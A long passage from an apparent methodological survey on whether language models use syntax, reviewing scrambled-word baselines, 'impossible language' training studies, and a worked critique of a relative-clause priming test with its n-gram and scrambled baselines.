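| Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Gulordava and colleagues' nonsensical sentences | 68.7 | 69.5 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
| Marvin and Linzen's minimal pairs | 88.1 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

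Shuffling blocks of four words barely lowered the probe scores. But the probes also detected plenty of structure in the model trained on random words, whose training data contained no sentences. The most likely explanation is that the probe learned to parse from its own training sentences. When Sinha and colleagues used a more powerful parser, the differences between the models nearly disappeared, with scores of 90.9% on the normal model, 91.2% on the shuffled one and 90.5% on the one trained on random words.

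The behavioural tests mostly separated the models much better than the probes did. On the Wikipedia sentences, the normal model scored 24 points higher than the one trained on shuffled blocks, whereas the two differed by only 1 to 2 points on the probes.

Even so, the model trained on shuffled words got 70.7% of Marvin and Linzen's pairs right. Some of these have only one noun, as in "The author laughs", and a model can learn from shuffled text that "author" and "laughs" tend to occur in the same sentence. A language model that scores 70% on this test is therefore well above chance but no better than a model trained without normal word order. The figure is rough, since it varied between versions of the same model with a standard deviation of 11.6 points.

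On the nonsensical sentences, the normal RoBERTa model scored 68.7% and the shuffled one 68.1%, so the normal model's score gives no evidence that it used word order. Some of the other figures are hard to trust. For example, the model trained on random words scored 65.4% on the Wikipedia sentences. Sinha and colleagues suspect that such results arise because the model gives both verb forms extremely low probabilities.

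### How word order gets back in

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues showed in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) that the shuffled models still encoded some information about word order. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal states for two words which word came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the shuffled one and 50.2% for the one without position embeddings.

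This shows that the shuffled model kept track of positions, which is less than knowing which orders are good English. But it's still surprising, since position should be useless in shuffled text. Abdou and colleagues identify three ways in which it remained useful:

- **Pieces of words stayed together.** Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words and split them into subwords afterwards. A tokenizer might split the Czech word "maluje" ("paints") into "ma" and "luje", and these always remain next to each other in the right order. The model can learn from them that neighbouring positions matter.
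- **Some original word pairs survived.** This happens most in short sentences, as the 1/n rule predicts.
- **Sentence length predicts vocabulary.** Some words are typical of short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you". Abdou and colleagues trained a small model on random words drawn from different lists for short and long sentences, and even that model's position embeddings picked up some structure.

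Sinha and colleagues also used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length could all have received the same permutation, which a model might learn to undo. They retrained the model with varied seeds and found little difference on most tasks. However, according to one description of this check, each sentence had a different seed, while according to another, only each fifth of the corpus did, which would leave just five permutations for each sentence length.

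Shuffling after the text has been split into subwords closes the first route, but it also breaks up the words. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that shuffling subwords raised surprisal more than shuffling words, especially in languages such as Finnish and Czech that have more subwords per word. Shuffling whole words makes more sense for finding out whether the vocabulary alone is enough to pass a test, while shuffling subwords is better for finding out what a learner can do without any order.

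Abdou and colleagues also tested the models on harder tasks, including WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The normal model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%, against 50% for guessing. A similar example is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who did the explaining, which only the word order shows. The shuffled model's good results on the earlier tasks therefore reflect how little those tasks depend on word order as much as what the model learned.

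### Sentences in which only the order gives the answer

In most sentences, the words themselves suggest who did what, and word order only confirms it. Given "chef", "onion" and "chopped", a reader can guess that the chef chopped the onion. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, studied sentences where this guess is wrong, such as "The onion chopped the chef".

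One study trained probes to tell subjects from objects in the internal states of BERT and GPT-2. The probes were accurate from the first layer onwards for nouns in their usual role, but only in the later layers for nouns in an unusual role. Because unusual roles are rare in real text, average accuracy over all sentences was high at every layer and hid this difference.

The researchers then swapped the subject and object of real sentences, so that each pair had the same words in a different order. In the later layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy, which was only possible using word order.

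A model might still use only a noun's approximate position, early or late in the sentence. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on them. Accuracy stayed high for nouns in their usual roles but fell close to chance for the others, so approximate position was not enough to identify unusual roles.

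These results concern internal states, but the same sentences also suit a behavioural test. If a designer scrambles only typical sentences, a model may score well only because the word order was redundant. Designers should therefore report scores on typical and swapped sentences separately.

### Models trained on "impossible" languages

More recent work on scrambled pretraining comes from a different debate. Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn real languages no more easily than languages no human could learn. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by altering English text in various ways and training a small GPT-2 from scratch on each version.

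On new sentences altered in the same way, perplexity was highest with a fresh permutation for each sentence, followed by one fixed permutation for each sentence length, then shuffling within windows of ten, five and three tokens. It was lowest for normal English. Fully reversed English had only slightly higher perplexity than its normal counterpart.

Part of this ranking would hold for any learner, because a fresh permutation adds unpredictability that no model can remove. The fixed permutations are a fairer test, but a left-to-right model has to apply them without knowing how long the sentence will be.

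Later studies with GPT-2 disagree about other languages. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained it on 12 languages and found that each was easier to learn than its shuffled versions, except Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder to learn than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) tested nine languages, with some milder alterations such as swapping the first and third tokens, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the altered version just as easily as the real one.

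Why a language is hard for these models matters more for the question of syntax. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns best when words that help predict each other are close together, as they still are after reversal but not after shuffling. Mayer Martins and colleagues found the same pattern in ten European languages, where surprisal was highest for completely irregular word order and reversal barely changed it. A model that doesn't represent phrases could also do better on text in which neighbouring words predict each other, as a bigram model would.

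*Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, a 2024 reply, argues that the altered languages should have been compared with ones whose rules depend on phrases. Kallini and colleagues did include one contrast closer to grammar. They replaced verb endings with a separate marker for singular or plural, placed either right after the verb or four words later. GPT-2 learned both rules, but it learned the four-word rule less well. That could reflect a bias against counting rules or just the greater distance.

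*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares some authors with the 2024 study, argues that the useful question is which impossible languages are hard for models to learn, rather than whether models can learn them. It proposes studying what this difficulty reveals about the biases that help with learning language.

### Larger models adapted to scrambled text

In November 2026, *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues) extended these tests to models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its normal counterpart.

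| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of part of the sentence | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed permutation for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Fresh permutation for each sentence | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

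Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which lets them master impossible languages. But the Llama and Qwen models had already learned from trillions of tokens of normal text before they were trained on scrambled text. The experiment therefore shows that a model that knows English can adjust to a consistent rearrangement of it, but doesn't test what a large model would learn from scrambled text alone.

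The effect of model size is also less regular than the conclusion suggests. Within the Qwen family, the gap for fixed permutations stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and narrowed only in the largest model. For fresh permutations, the gap grew slightly with size, as expected if larger models gain more from order when there is an order to learn.

### When the input is merely unfamiliar

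A model trained only on normal text may do badly on scrambled sentences because it was never trained on any. To measure how much this matters, Sinha and colleagues scrambled each test sentence in 100 ways and tested RoBERTa models on the results. All the models were pretrained on normal text, but some were fine-tuned on normal examples and others on scrambled ones.

| Task | Normal examples, normal test | Normal examples, scrambled test | Scrambled examples, scrambled test |
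|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1% | 68.1% | 80.0% |
| QNLI | 92.5% | 81.1% | 87.5% |
| PAWS | 94.5% | 62.2% | 65.2% |

Scrambling the words in MNLI test sentences lowered the score by 18 points, but training on scrambled examples recovered 12 of them. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar input, and at most 6 points came from the loss of word order. On PAWS, such training recovered only 3 of the 32 points lost, so that task does depend on word order.

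Current models can extract a lot from scrambled input. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), reasoning models read a written chain of reasoning for a competition mathematics problem and then had to give the answer. They got between 62 and 90% of the answers right when the words of the chain were shuffled, but at most 2.7% when random words replaced them. Extracting an answer from a chain of reasoning evidently depends much more on the words than on their order, though this may not be true of writing the chain.

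The internal states of large models change when the words are scrambled. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two models represent the same set of sentences. Similarity was 0.47 when both models received normal sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases and 0.22 when one received scrambled versions. The drop with scrambling may reflect lost structure, unfamiliar input or both.

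A capable model may also work out the original order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) notes that a scrambled sentence often has several valid reorderings, and reports that models can frequently explain the meaning of a scrambled expression without restoring its exact form. A model that reconstructs a sentence will usually choose the most plausible version, so it would turn the words of "The onion chopped the chef" into a sentence about a chef chopping an onion. This is another reason to include swapped sentences in the test.

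### Interpreting a pass or a failure

If the scrambled baseline passes a test, that test can't support a claim about syntax. If it scores above chance but doesn't pass, models should be compared with its score instead of with chance, as with the 70.7% on Marvin and Linzen's pairs.

For adaptation, the figure to compare is the difference between the two constructions, because training on scrambled sentences can make normal sentences less probable in general. In an invented example, adapting a model to normal object relatives lowers surprisal by 12 bits on new object relatives and by 7 on subject relatives, an advantage of 5 bits. Adapting it to scrambled object relatives instead raises surprisal by 2 bits on object relatives and by 6 on subject relatives. Object relatives still have an advantage of 4 bits, so the words alone can produce most of the original effect.

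If the advantage disappears, the researcher should also test the adapted model on new scrambled sentences of both kinds. An advantage there would mean that the model had learned the typical vocabulary but couldn't apply it to normal sentences. The baseline would then have failed because of the mismatch, and vocabulary could still explain the original result.

For scrambled test input, the equivalent check is to train the model further on scrambled examples, as Sinha and colleagues did. If further training isn't possible, the researcher can put an unrelated scrambled sentence before a normal test sentence. A large drop in the score would suggest that scrambled text impairs the model's performance even when the test sentence is intact.

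Once these checks have ruled out unfamiliarity, a failure shows that passing the test requires some information about word order, though not necessarily syntactic information. Scrambling also destroys marker bigrams, fixed positions and the order of the nouns, so the researcher still needs an n-gram baseline and items in which these cues conflict with the grammar.

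## A worked case: the relative-clause priming test rerun with two baselines

In 2019, Prasad and colleagues used priming by adaptation to argue that language models track abstract properties of relative clauses. A year later, Kodner and Gupta reran the test with an n-gram model and with scrambled adaptation sentences, and reproduced most of the results. Because the original test was carefully controlled, the rerun shows which cues can remain despite ordinary precautions, but as a rebuttal it proves less than it seems to.

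### Seven structures built from nearly the same words

Prasad and colleagues wrote seven templates. Five produce relative clauses, and the other two join a pair of verbs with "and". A reduced relative clause leaves out "that" or "that was".

| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Unreduced object relative | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country. |
| Reduced object relative | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country. |
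| Unreduced passive relative | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the beautiful country. |
| Reduced passive relative | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the beautiful country. |
| Active subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy quickly searched the buildings. |
| Coordination, thing as subject | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country. |
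| Coordination, person as subject | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and quickly searched the buildings. |

They filled the templates from lists of 223 verbs, 164 nouns, 78 adjectives and 24 adverbs. To keep the sentences plausible, they sorted the words into small classes and specified by hand which classes could combine. For example, friends, cousins, partners, siblings and colleagues formed one class, which could be the subject of 38 verbs.

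One template, coordination with a thing as subject, did not meet this constraint. It copies the word order of the object relatives, so it often produces nonsense such as "The equation reviewed the physicists and challenged the method." Kodner and Gupta are therefore not quite right to describe all the sentences as plausible.

The program also varied the sentences at random. It made 40% of the nouns plural, gave half the noun phrases an adjective, and put "very" or a similar word before 40% of the adjectives. It also added an adverb before or after half the verbs. Prasad and colleagues generated five lists this way, each with 20 adaptation sentences and 50 test sentences per structure. Within a list, the adaptation and test sentences shared function words but no content words, apart from some modifiers.

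### Calculating the adaptation effect

The researchers used 75 LSTMs already trained on Wikipedia text. The networks came in five sizes. For each size, five networks had been trained on 2 million tokens, five on 10 million and five on 20 million, with a different sample of text each time.

The raw effect of structure X on structure Y is the fall in average surprisal per word on the Y test sentences, after a copy of the network has trained further on the 20 X adaptation sentences:

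A(Y | X) = S(Y) − S_X(Y)

S(Y) is the surprisal before adaptation and S_X(Y) the surprisal after it. The regression correction then subtracts the part of the fall that the starting surprisal predicts:

AE(Y | X) = A(Y | X) − β × S(Y)

S(Y) is measured from the overall mean, and β, the slope of the fitted line, was 0.061. As an invented example, suppose one structure starts 1 bit above the mean and falls by 0.70 bits, while another starts 1 bit below and falls by 0.55 bits. The corrected effects are 0.70 − 0.061 = 0.639 bits and 0.55 + 0.061 = 0.611 bits, so most of the apparent difference came from the starting points.

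### The original results, and a control that already raised doubts

For all seven structures, adaptation helped most on new sentences with the same structure. The advantage over other structures ranged from 0.20 bits per word for reduced passives to 0.51 for unreduced object relatives.

Prasad and colleagues then compared broader groups. Networks adapted to one kind of coordination improved 0.35 bits more on the other kind than on relative clauses, even though the sentences of one kind were often nonsense. Networks adapted to one kind of relative clause improved only 0.08 bits more on other kinds than on coordination. Adaptation also transferred better between relative clauses that matched in voice (active or passive) or in whether they were reduced.

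They concluded that the networks organise these sentences hierarchically. Sentences of the same type are closest together, then those that share voice or reduction, then relative clauses in general. This hierarchy groups types of sentence rather than grouping words into phrases. A model could arrive at much the same hierarchy by counting shared function words, because sentences of the same type share the most.

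The researchers anticipated this problem and ran their own control. They adapted networks with no previous training, so the 20 adaptation sentences were all these networks had learned from. Such a network can respond to a repeated "that" or "by" but can't have learned that "cake" resembles "bread". To compare it with a trained network, they divided the adaptation effect within a class of sentences by the effect outside it. A ratio above 1 means that sentences in the class prime each other more than they prime other sentences.

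The untrained networks had ratios above 1 for every class tested. Trained networks had higher ratios for sentences with the same type of relative clause and for sentences that matched in reduction, so repeated function words alone couldn't explain those two results. But for relative clauses as a whole, trained networks did no better than untrained ones. These clauses share a gap, the most abstract property in the study. Prasad and colleagues suggest that even the untrained networks could separate relative clauses from coordination because only coordination contained "and".

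Two other results fit poorly with a syntactic explanation. The ratios fell as the training text grew from 2 to 20 million tokens. And networks that grouped object relatives more closely with other relative clauses were no better at subject-verb agreement across an object relative.

The untrained control left typical vocabulary and short word sequences as possible explanations. Kodner and Gupta tested both.

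### The two baselines

For the word-sequence baseline, Kodner and Gupta trained n-gram models of up to four words with Kneser-Ney smoothing. They kept the original adaptation and test sentences but had to use less training text, because an n-gram model doesn't give recent sentences extra weight. Suppose "that" occurs 800 times in the training text, 150 of them before "the", and the adaptation sentences add 12 more cases of "that the". Ignoring smoothing, the probability of "the" after "that" rises from 150/800 to 162/812, which lowers its surprisal by 0.09 bits. With 100 times as much training text, the same 12 cases would lower it by only 0.001 bits. Kodner and Gupta therefore trained 20 models on separate parts of WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles.

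For the vocabulary baseline, they adapted the original trained LSTMs, which van Schijndel had shared with them, to scrambled versions of the adaptation sentences, each in its own random order. They left the test sentences in normal order.

The table shows whether each system improved more on the structure it had adapted to than on the others. The original figures are in bits per word.

| Structure | LSTMs, normal sentences | n-gram models | LSTMs, scrambled sentences |
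|---|---|---|---|
| Unreduced object relative | 0.51 | Yes | Yes |
| Reduced object relative | 0.34 | Yes | Yes |
| Unreduced passive relative | 0.46 | Reversed | Yes |
| Reduced passive relative | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Active subject relative | 0.39 | Yes | Yes |
| Coordination, thing as subject | 0.29 | Yes, but not significant | Yes |
| Coordination, person as subject | 0.29 | Yes | No |

Each baseline therefore showed the advantage in six of the seven structures. For the n-gram models, Kodner and Gupta write that the advantage appeared in six structures and that six differences were significant, but only five structures had a significant advantage in the expected direction. The sixth significant difference, for the unreduced passive, was in the opposite direction, and the advantage for coordination with a thing as subject wasn't significant.

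For the scrambled baseline, coordination with a person as subject is the exception according to the paper's text, but all seven differences are significant according to the figure caption. Both statements are true if that structure differed significantly in the wrong direction.

The baselines also failed in opposite ways when Kodner and Gupta compared relative clauses with coordination:

| Adapted to | LSTMs, normal sentences | n-gram models | LSTMs, scrambled sentences |
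|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clauses | More improvement on other relative clauses | No significant difference | More improvement on other relative clauses |
| Coordination | More improvement on the other coordination | More improvement on the other coordination | More improvement on relative clauses |

The n-gram result makes sense because the two coordination templates have the same word order, while the relative clauses differ from one another. It is unclear why scrambled coordination helped relative clauses more.

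Neither baseline passed the whole test. Kodner and Gupta propose that the original LSTMs got their larger effects by combining word order with lexical similarity, and they cite the baselines' complementary failures as support. This is plausible, but they didn't build a model with both cues and no syntax.

### How large were the baseline effects?

Kodner and Gupta concede that both baselines produced smaller effects than the original LSTMs, but they reply that Prasad and colleagues never said how large an effect had to be. The original criterion was a statistically significant difference, and with so many networks and sentences, almost any difference is significant. The standard errors were about 0.001 bits, so an advantage of 0.01 bits would have met it.

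The results for voice and reduction can be compared directly by size. For the baselines, the table gives the average adaptation effect, with the gain over the last row in brackets. For the original LSTMs, it gives only the gain, which follows from the published regression coefficients.

| Adaptation and test sentences match in | LSTMs, normal sentences | LSTMs, scrambled sentences | n-gram models |
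|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and reduction | (+0.314) | 0.65 (+0.22) | 0.610 (+0.038) |
| Voice only | (+0.143) | 0.53 (+0.10) | 0.594 (+0.022) |
| Reduction only | (+0.085) | 0.53 (+0.10) | 0.575 (+0.003) |
| Neither | (0) | 0.43 (0) | 0.572 (0) |

The n-gram gains are at most 15% of the original ones, so a modest threshold would have excluded them. The scrambled sentences are a much more serious problem for the original conclusion. They produced about 70% of the gain from matching in voice and from matching in both voice and reduction. For reduction alone, they produced at least as large a gain as the normal sentences, so the original result is no evidence that the LSTMs track reduction as a structural property.

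The two baselines' gains sum to 0.26 out of the original 0.314 for a match in both and 0.12 out of the original 0.143 for voice. This roughly fits the proposal that vocabulary and word order together explain the effect. It's only a rough check, since the n-gram models were trained on different text and the two cues' effects may not be additive.

A fixed threshold in bits would not have worked, because the size of the effect depends on the network, the training text and the sentences. The effect has to be compared with a baseline on the same items. The effect of matching in voice exceeded the scrambled baseline by about 0.04 bits, and the effect of matching in reduction did not exceed it.

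### Which cues survive scrambling

Kodner and Gupta call the scrambled baseline a test of lexical similarity and attribute its success to the felicity constraint. But scrambling also leaves every function word in the sentence. Here are two of the example sentences in random order:

- Unreduced passive relative: "by country the employee was divided that the conspiracy welcomed beautiful the"
- Active subject relative: "searched the that conspiracy buildings quickly employee the welcomed the"

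The words "was" and "by" still mark the first sentence as a passive. The test sentences have new nouns and verbs, but the passive ones also contain "by", so a network that has only learned to expect "by" will improve on them.

The main verb is another cue. A conspiracy can divide a country but can't search buildings, so Prasad and colleagues had to use different main verbs when the subject was a person. The test sentences contain neither "divided" nor "searched", but their main verbs also depend on whether the subject is a thing or a person.

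Together, these two cues are enough to identify every structure:

| Structure | Function words, apart from "the" | Main verb suits |
|---|---|---|
| Unreduced object relative | that | a thing |
| Reduced object relative | none | a thing |
| Unreduced passive relative | that, was, by | a thing |
| Reduced passive relative | by | a thing |
| Active subject relative | that | a person |
| Coordination, thing as subject | and | a thing |
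| Coordination, person as subject | and | a person |

The results differ in every row. The scrambled baseline had its largest relative advantage on unreduced passives, the structure with the most function words of its own. Scrambled sentences did as well as normal ones on matching in reduction, which mostly depends on whether both sentences contain "that".

The felicity constraint may therefore have contributed less than Kodner and Gupta suppose. Deleting the function words from the scrambled adaptation sentences would be one way to test this. If the advantage remained, the type of vocabulary would be enough to produce it.

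### The scrambled baseline may still have syntax

Kodner and Gupta describe both baselines as non-syntactic. That is true of the n-gram models, but the LSTMs were trained on normal Wikipedia text before they saw any scrambled sentences, and they still had whatever syntax they had learned from it.

A network that has learned how English passives work might assign higher probability to passives, in their usual word order, after a jumble of words containing "was" and "by". The scrambled words would trigger this effect, but what the network has learned about structure would help produce it.

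The experiment therefore shows that a network doesn't need structured sentences to produce the adaptation effect. This undermines the original argument that a larger fall in surprisal is a response to shared structure. However, the experiment doesn't show that a network without syntax would pass the test. To show that, a researcher would have to train the network on scrambled text from the beginning, as Sinha and colleagues later did with RoBERTa, and then adapt it.

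### A reply from one of the original authors

One of the original authors replied within the year in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize* (Bhattacharya and van Schijndel, 2020). The paper argues that priming is much stronger in syntactic models than in non-syntactic ones, so the rebuttal shows the need for reasonable baselines but doesn't discredit the method. This argument is fair for the n-gram models but not for the scrambled baseline, which used the same LSTMs as the original study and reproduced most of the effect of voice. Calling those LSTMs "syntactic models" also assumes what the test was supposed to establish.

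Bhattacharya and van Schijndel used the scrambled baseline in their own study and counted only the adaptation effect above it. They tested five LSTMs trained on 80 million tokens. The test covered eight constructions with a filler and a gap, with 15 adaptation sentences and 25 test sentences for each. Some constructions were acceptable ("Who is it important to invite to our party?") and others were not ("What did Will ask why John read?"). Each group primed the other more than scrambled sentences did. The researchers conclude that the networks have a general representation of fillers and gaps, because the researchers see nothing else that both groups share.

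But the adaptation and test sentences also share word sequences. Nearly all are questions that begin with a word such as "what" or "who" followed by an auxiliary. Some acceptable adaptation sentences begin with the same six words as unacceptable test sentences, "What did they not like that". Scrambling destroys these sequences, so they could explain the excess over the scrambled baseline. An n-gram baseline, the other half of the rebuttal, would have been the obvious way to check this.

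The study handled another cue, the word "which", better. Sentences with a phrase such as "which book" primed each other, as they should if the networks had learned that these phrases make some questions more acceptable. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel noticed that the repeated word could explain this, so they also compared surprisal directly. The networks assigned higher surprisal to the questions with "which" phrases than to those without, whereas people show the opposite pattern, so the priming probably came from the repeated word.

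### Later work on the same questions

*Discourse Context Predictability Effects in Hindi Word Order* (2022) adapted an LSTM to the sentence before each test sentence, and separately adapted a trigram model to measure the effect of repeated words. Adapting the LSTM to five preceding sentences instead of one didn't improve its predictions for sentences with a fronted object.

Prasad and Linzen, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, returned to relative-clause priming in *SPAWNing Structural Priming Predictions from a Cognitively Motivated Parser* (2024), using a parser whose grammar they specified themselves. They list the 2019 approach among those that don't explicitly model syntactic structure. One version of their parser gives "the cat examined by the doctor" the same structure as "the cat which was examined by the doctor", with the missing words present but silent. The other gives the two phrases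 different structures. None of the first version's nine sets of predictions matched the pattern of priming in an experiment with people, while some of the second version's did.

Kodner and Gupta ask whether a system without syntax fails the test. A designer should also check that a system with syntax passes, which could fill a gap in the original test. A parser with a known grammar can serve as this second baseline. Its grammar also specifies what "shared structure" means, which linguists dispute even for reduced and unreduced relatives.

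Another option is to change a model's internal states and see how its predictions change. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses this method and reports that constructions overlap considerably and that rarer ones rely on mechanisms from more frequent ones. Transfer was stronger between constructions with the same type of filler, so similar words may account for part of it.

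### The repairs that Kodner and Gupta proposed

Kodner and Gupta recommend a measure of success that separates real models from baselines. They also suggest adding nonsense sentences, but these would still contain "that", "was" and "by". A failure on them would also be hard to interpret, as GPT-2 large's biased response to the nonsensical primes in PRIME-LM shows.

The paper rejects a stricter option, in which the training, adaptation and test sentences would share no words, because a model can't generalise to words it has never seen.

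Kodner and Gupta's more radical suggestion is to test for the consequences of syntax instead of syntax itself. Researchers would write questions about natural text that a system could answer only by parsing difficult sentences. A model that answered them may as well have syntax for practical purposes. Using natural text removes the uniformity of templates, but Kodner and Gupta acknowledge that such tasks have surface cues of their own. A failure would also be ambiguous, as it was for BERT on HANS, because a model can have grammatical information and not use it for the task.

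### How to design the test now

The simplest improvement is to choose sentences that contain exactly the same words:

- Object relative: "The lawyer that the doctor admired left the office."
- Subject relative: "The lawyer that admired the doctor left the office."

Either person could admire the other, and either could leave the office, so the sentences can be plausible without using different words. A scrambled baseline should therefore show no advantage. If it does, something is wrong with the items or the procedure.

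The pair "that the" still separates the two sentences, so the test needs another comparison in which that pair appears on both sides:

- Relative clause: "The rumour that the doctor heard worried the lawyer."
- Clause without a gap: "The rumour that the doctor resigned worried the lawyer."

In the first sentence, the rumour is what the doctor heard. In the second, the clause is complete and gives the content of the rumour. The parts of speech come in the same order in both. The remaining cue is verb type, since "heard" normally takes an object and "resigned" doesn't. Training an n-gram model on tags that distinguish these verbs would show how much of the result that cue could explain. A model that passes both comparisons can't be relying on "that the" alone or on verb type alone, though it could still be using a different cue for each.

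To measure adaptation without the regression, a researcher can adapt one copy of the model to object relatives and another to subject relatives, then test both copies on the same sentences:

advantage(object) = S_subject(object) − S_object(object)

For object relatives, the advantage is their surprisal after adaptation to subject relatives minus their surprisal after adaptation to other object relatives. This is the two-prime comparison of Sinclair and colleagues, who point out that it also works for adapted models. As in their test, the advantage should be positive for both subject and object relatives.

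Current models can also read the 20 sentences as context, without further training. An ordinary n-gram model is then useless as a baseline, because its window doesn't reach back to the prime. The researcher would have to add the primes to its counts, as Kodner and Gupta did, or scramble the primes. Both sides of the comparison should also have the same number of primes. Sinclair and colleagues found that priming grew steadily from one prime to five, but they compared each series with a single prime of the other structure, so the longer context may have contributed to the increase.

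*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, October 2026) shows how to report the size of an effect. It tests whether a misleading sentence affects how a model interprets the text that follows. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, and has to give this up at "ran". The study measures whether a model then prefers "While the nurse washed the baby" to "While the nurse washed, the baby", that is, whether it again treats the noun as the verb's object.

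The misleading sentence differs from an ordinary one in its verb and its missing comma, and either could affect the result. Ding therefore compares four primes, with "hunted" or "slept" and with or without the comma:

effect = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

This subtracts whatever the verb and the comma each contribute separately, so only their interaction is left. The difference of differences for fillers and gaps isolates an interaction in the same way.

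Ding then repeats the measurement with a prime in which the deer is the object: "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods." Averaged over 22 models, the misleading sentence had 76% of the effect of this positive control. That percentage is much easier to interpret than the raw effect of 0.72 nats (units of natural-log probability).

The study also includes a prime that contains the string "hunted the deer" in a passive clause, where the deer can't be the object. In the median model, this prime had 12% of the misleading sentence's effect, but in Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models tested, it had 45%. A surface cue that is weak in most models can therefore still matter a good deal in a particular one.

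Ding wrote down the predictions for each confirmatory experiment before collecting its data, and held out 48 sets of sentences until the analysis was fixed. The effect was again positive in all 22 models on the held-out sets, with a median of 0.36 nats. Ding calculated the margins of error by resampling both primes and targets, which shows whether the result depends on a few sentences. The statistical models in the 2019 study grouped the data by adaptation list and Wikipedia sample but not by sentence.

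For the relative-clause test, a parser with a known grammar could serve as the positive control. The researcher would decide in advance how far the language model's advantage must exceed the best baseline's. The baselines would include a network trained from the start on scrambled text.
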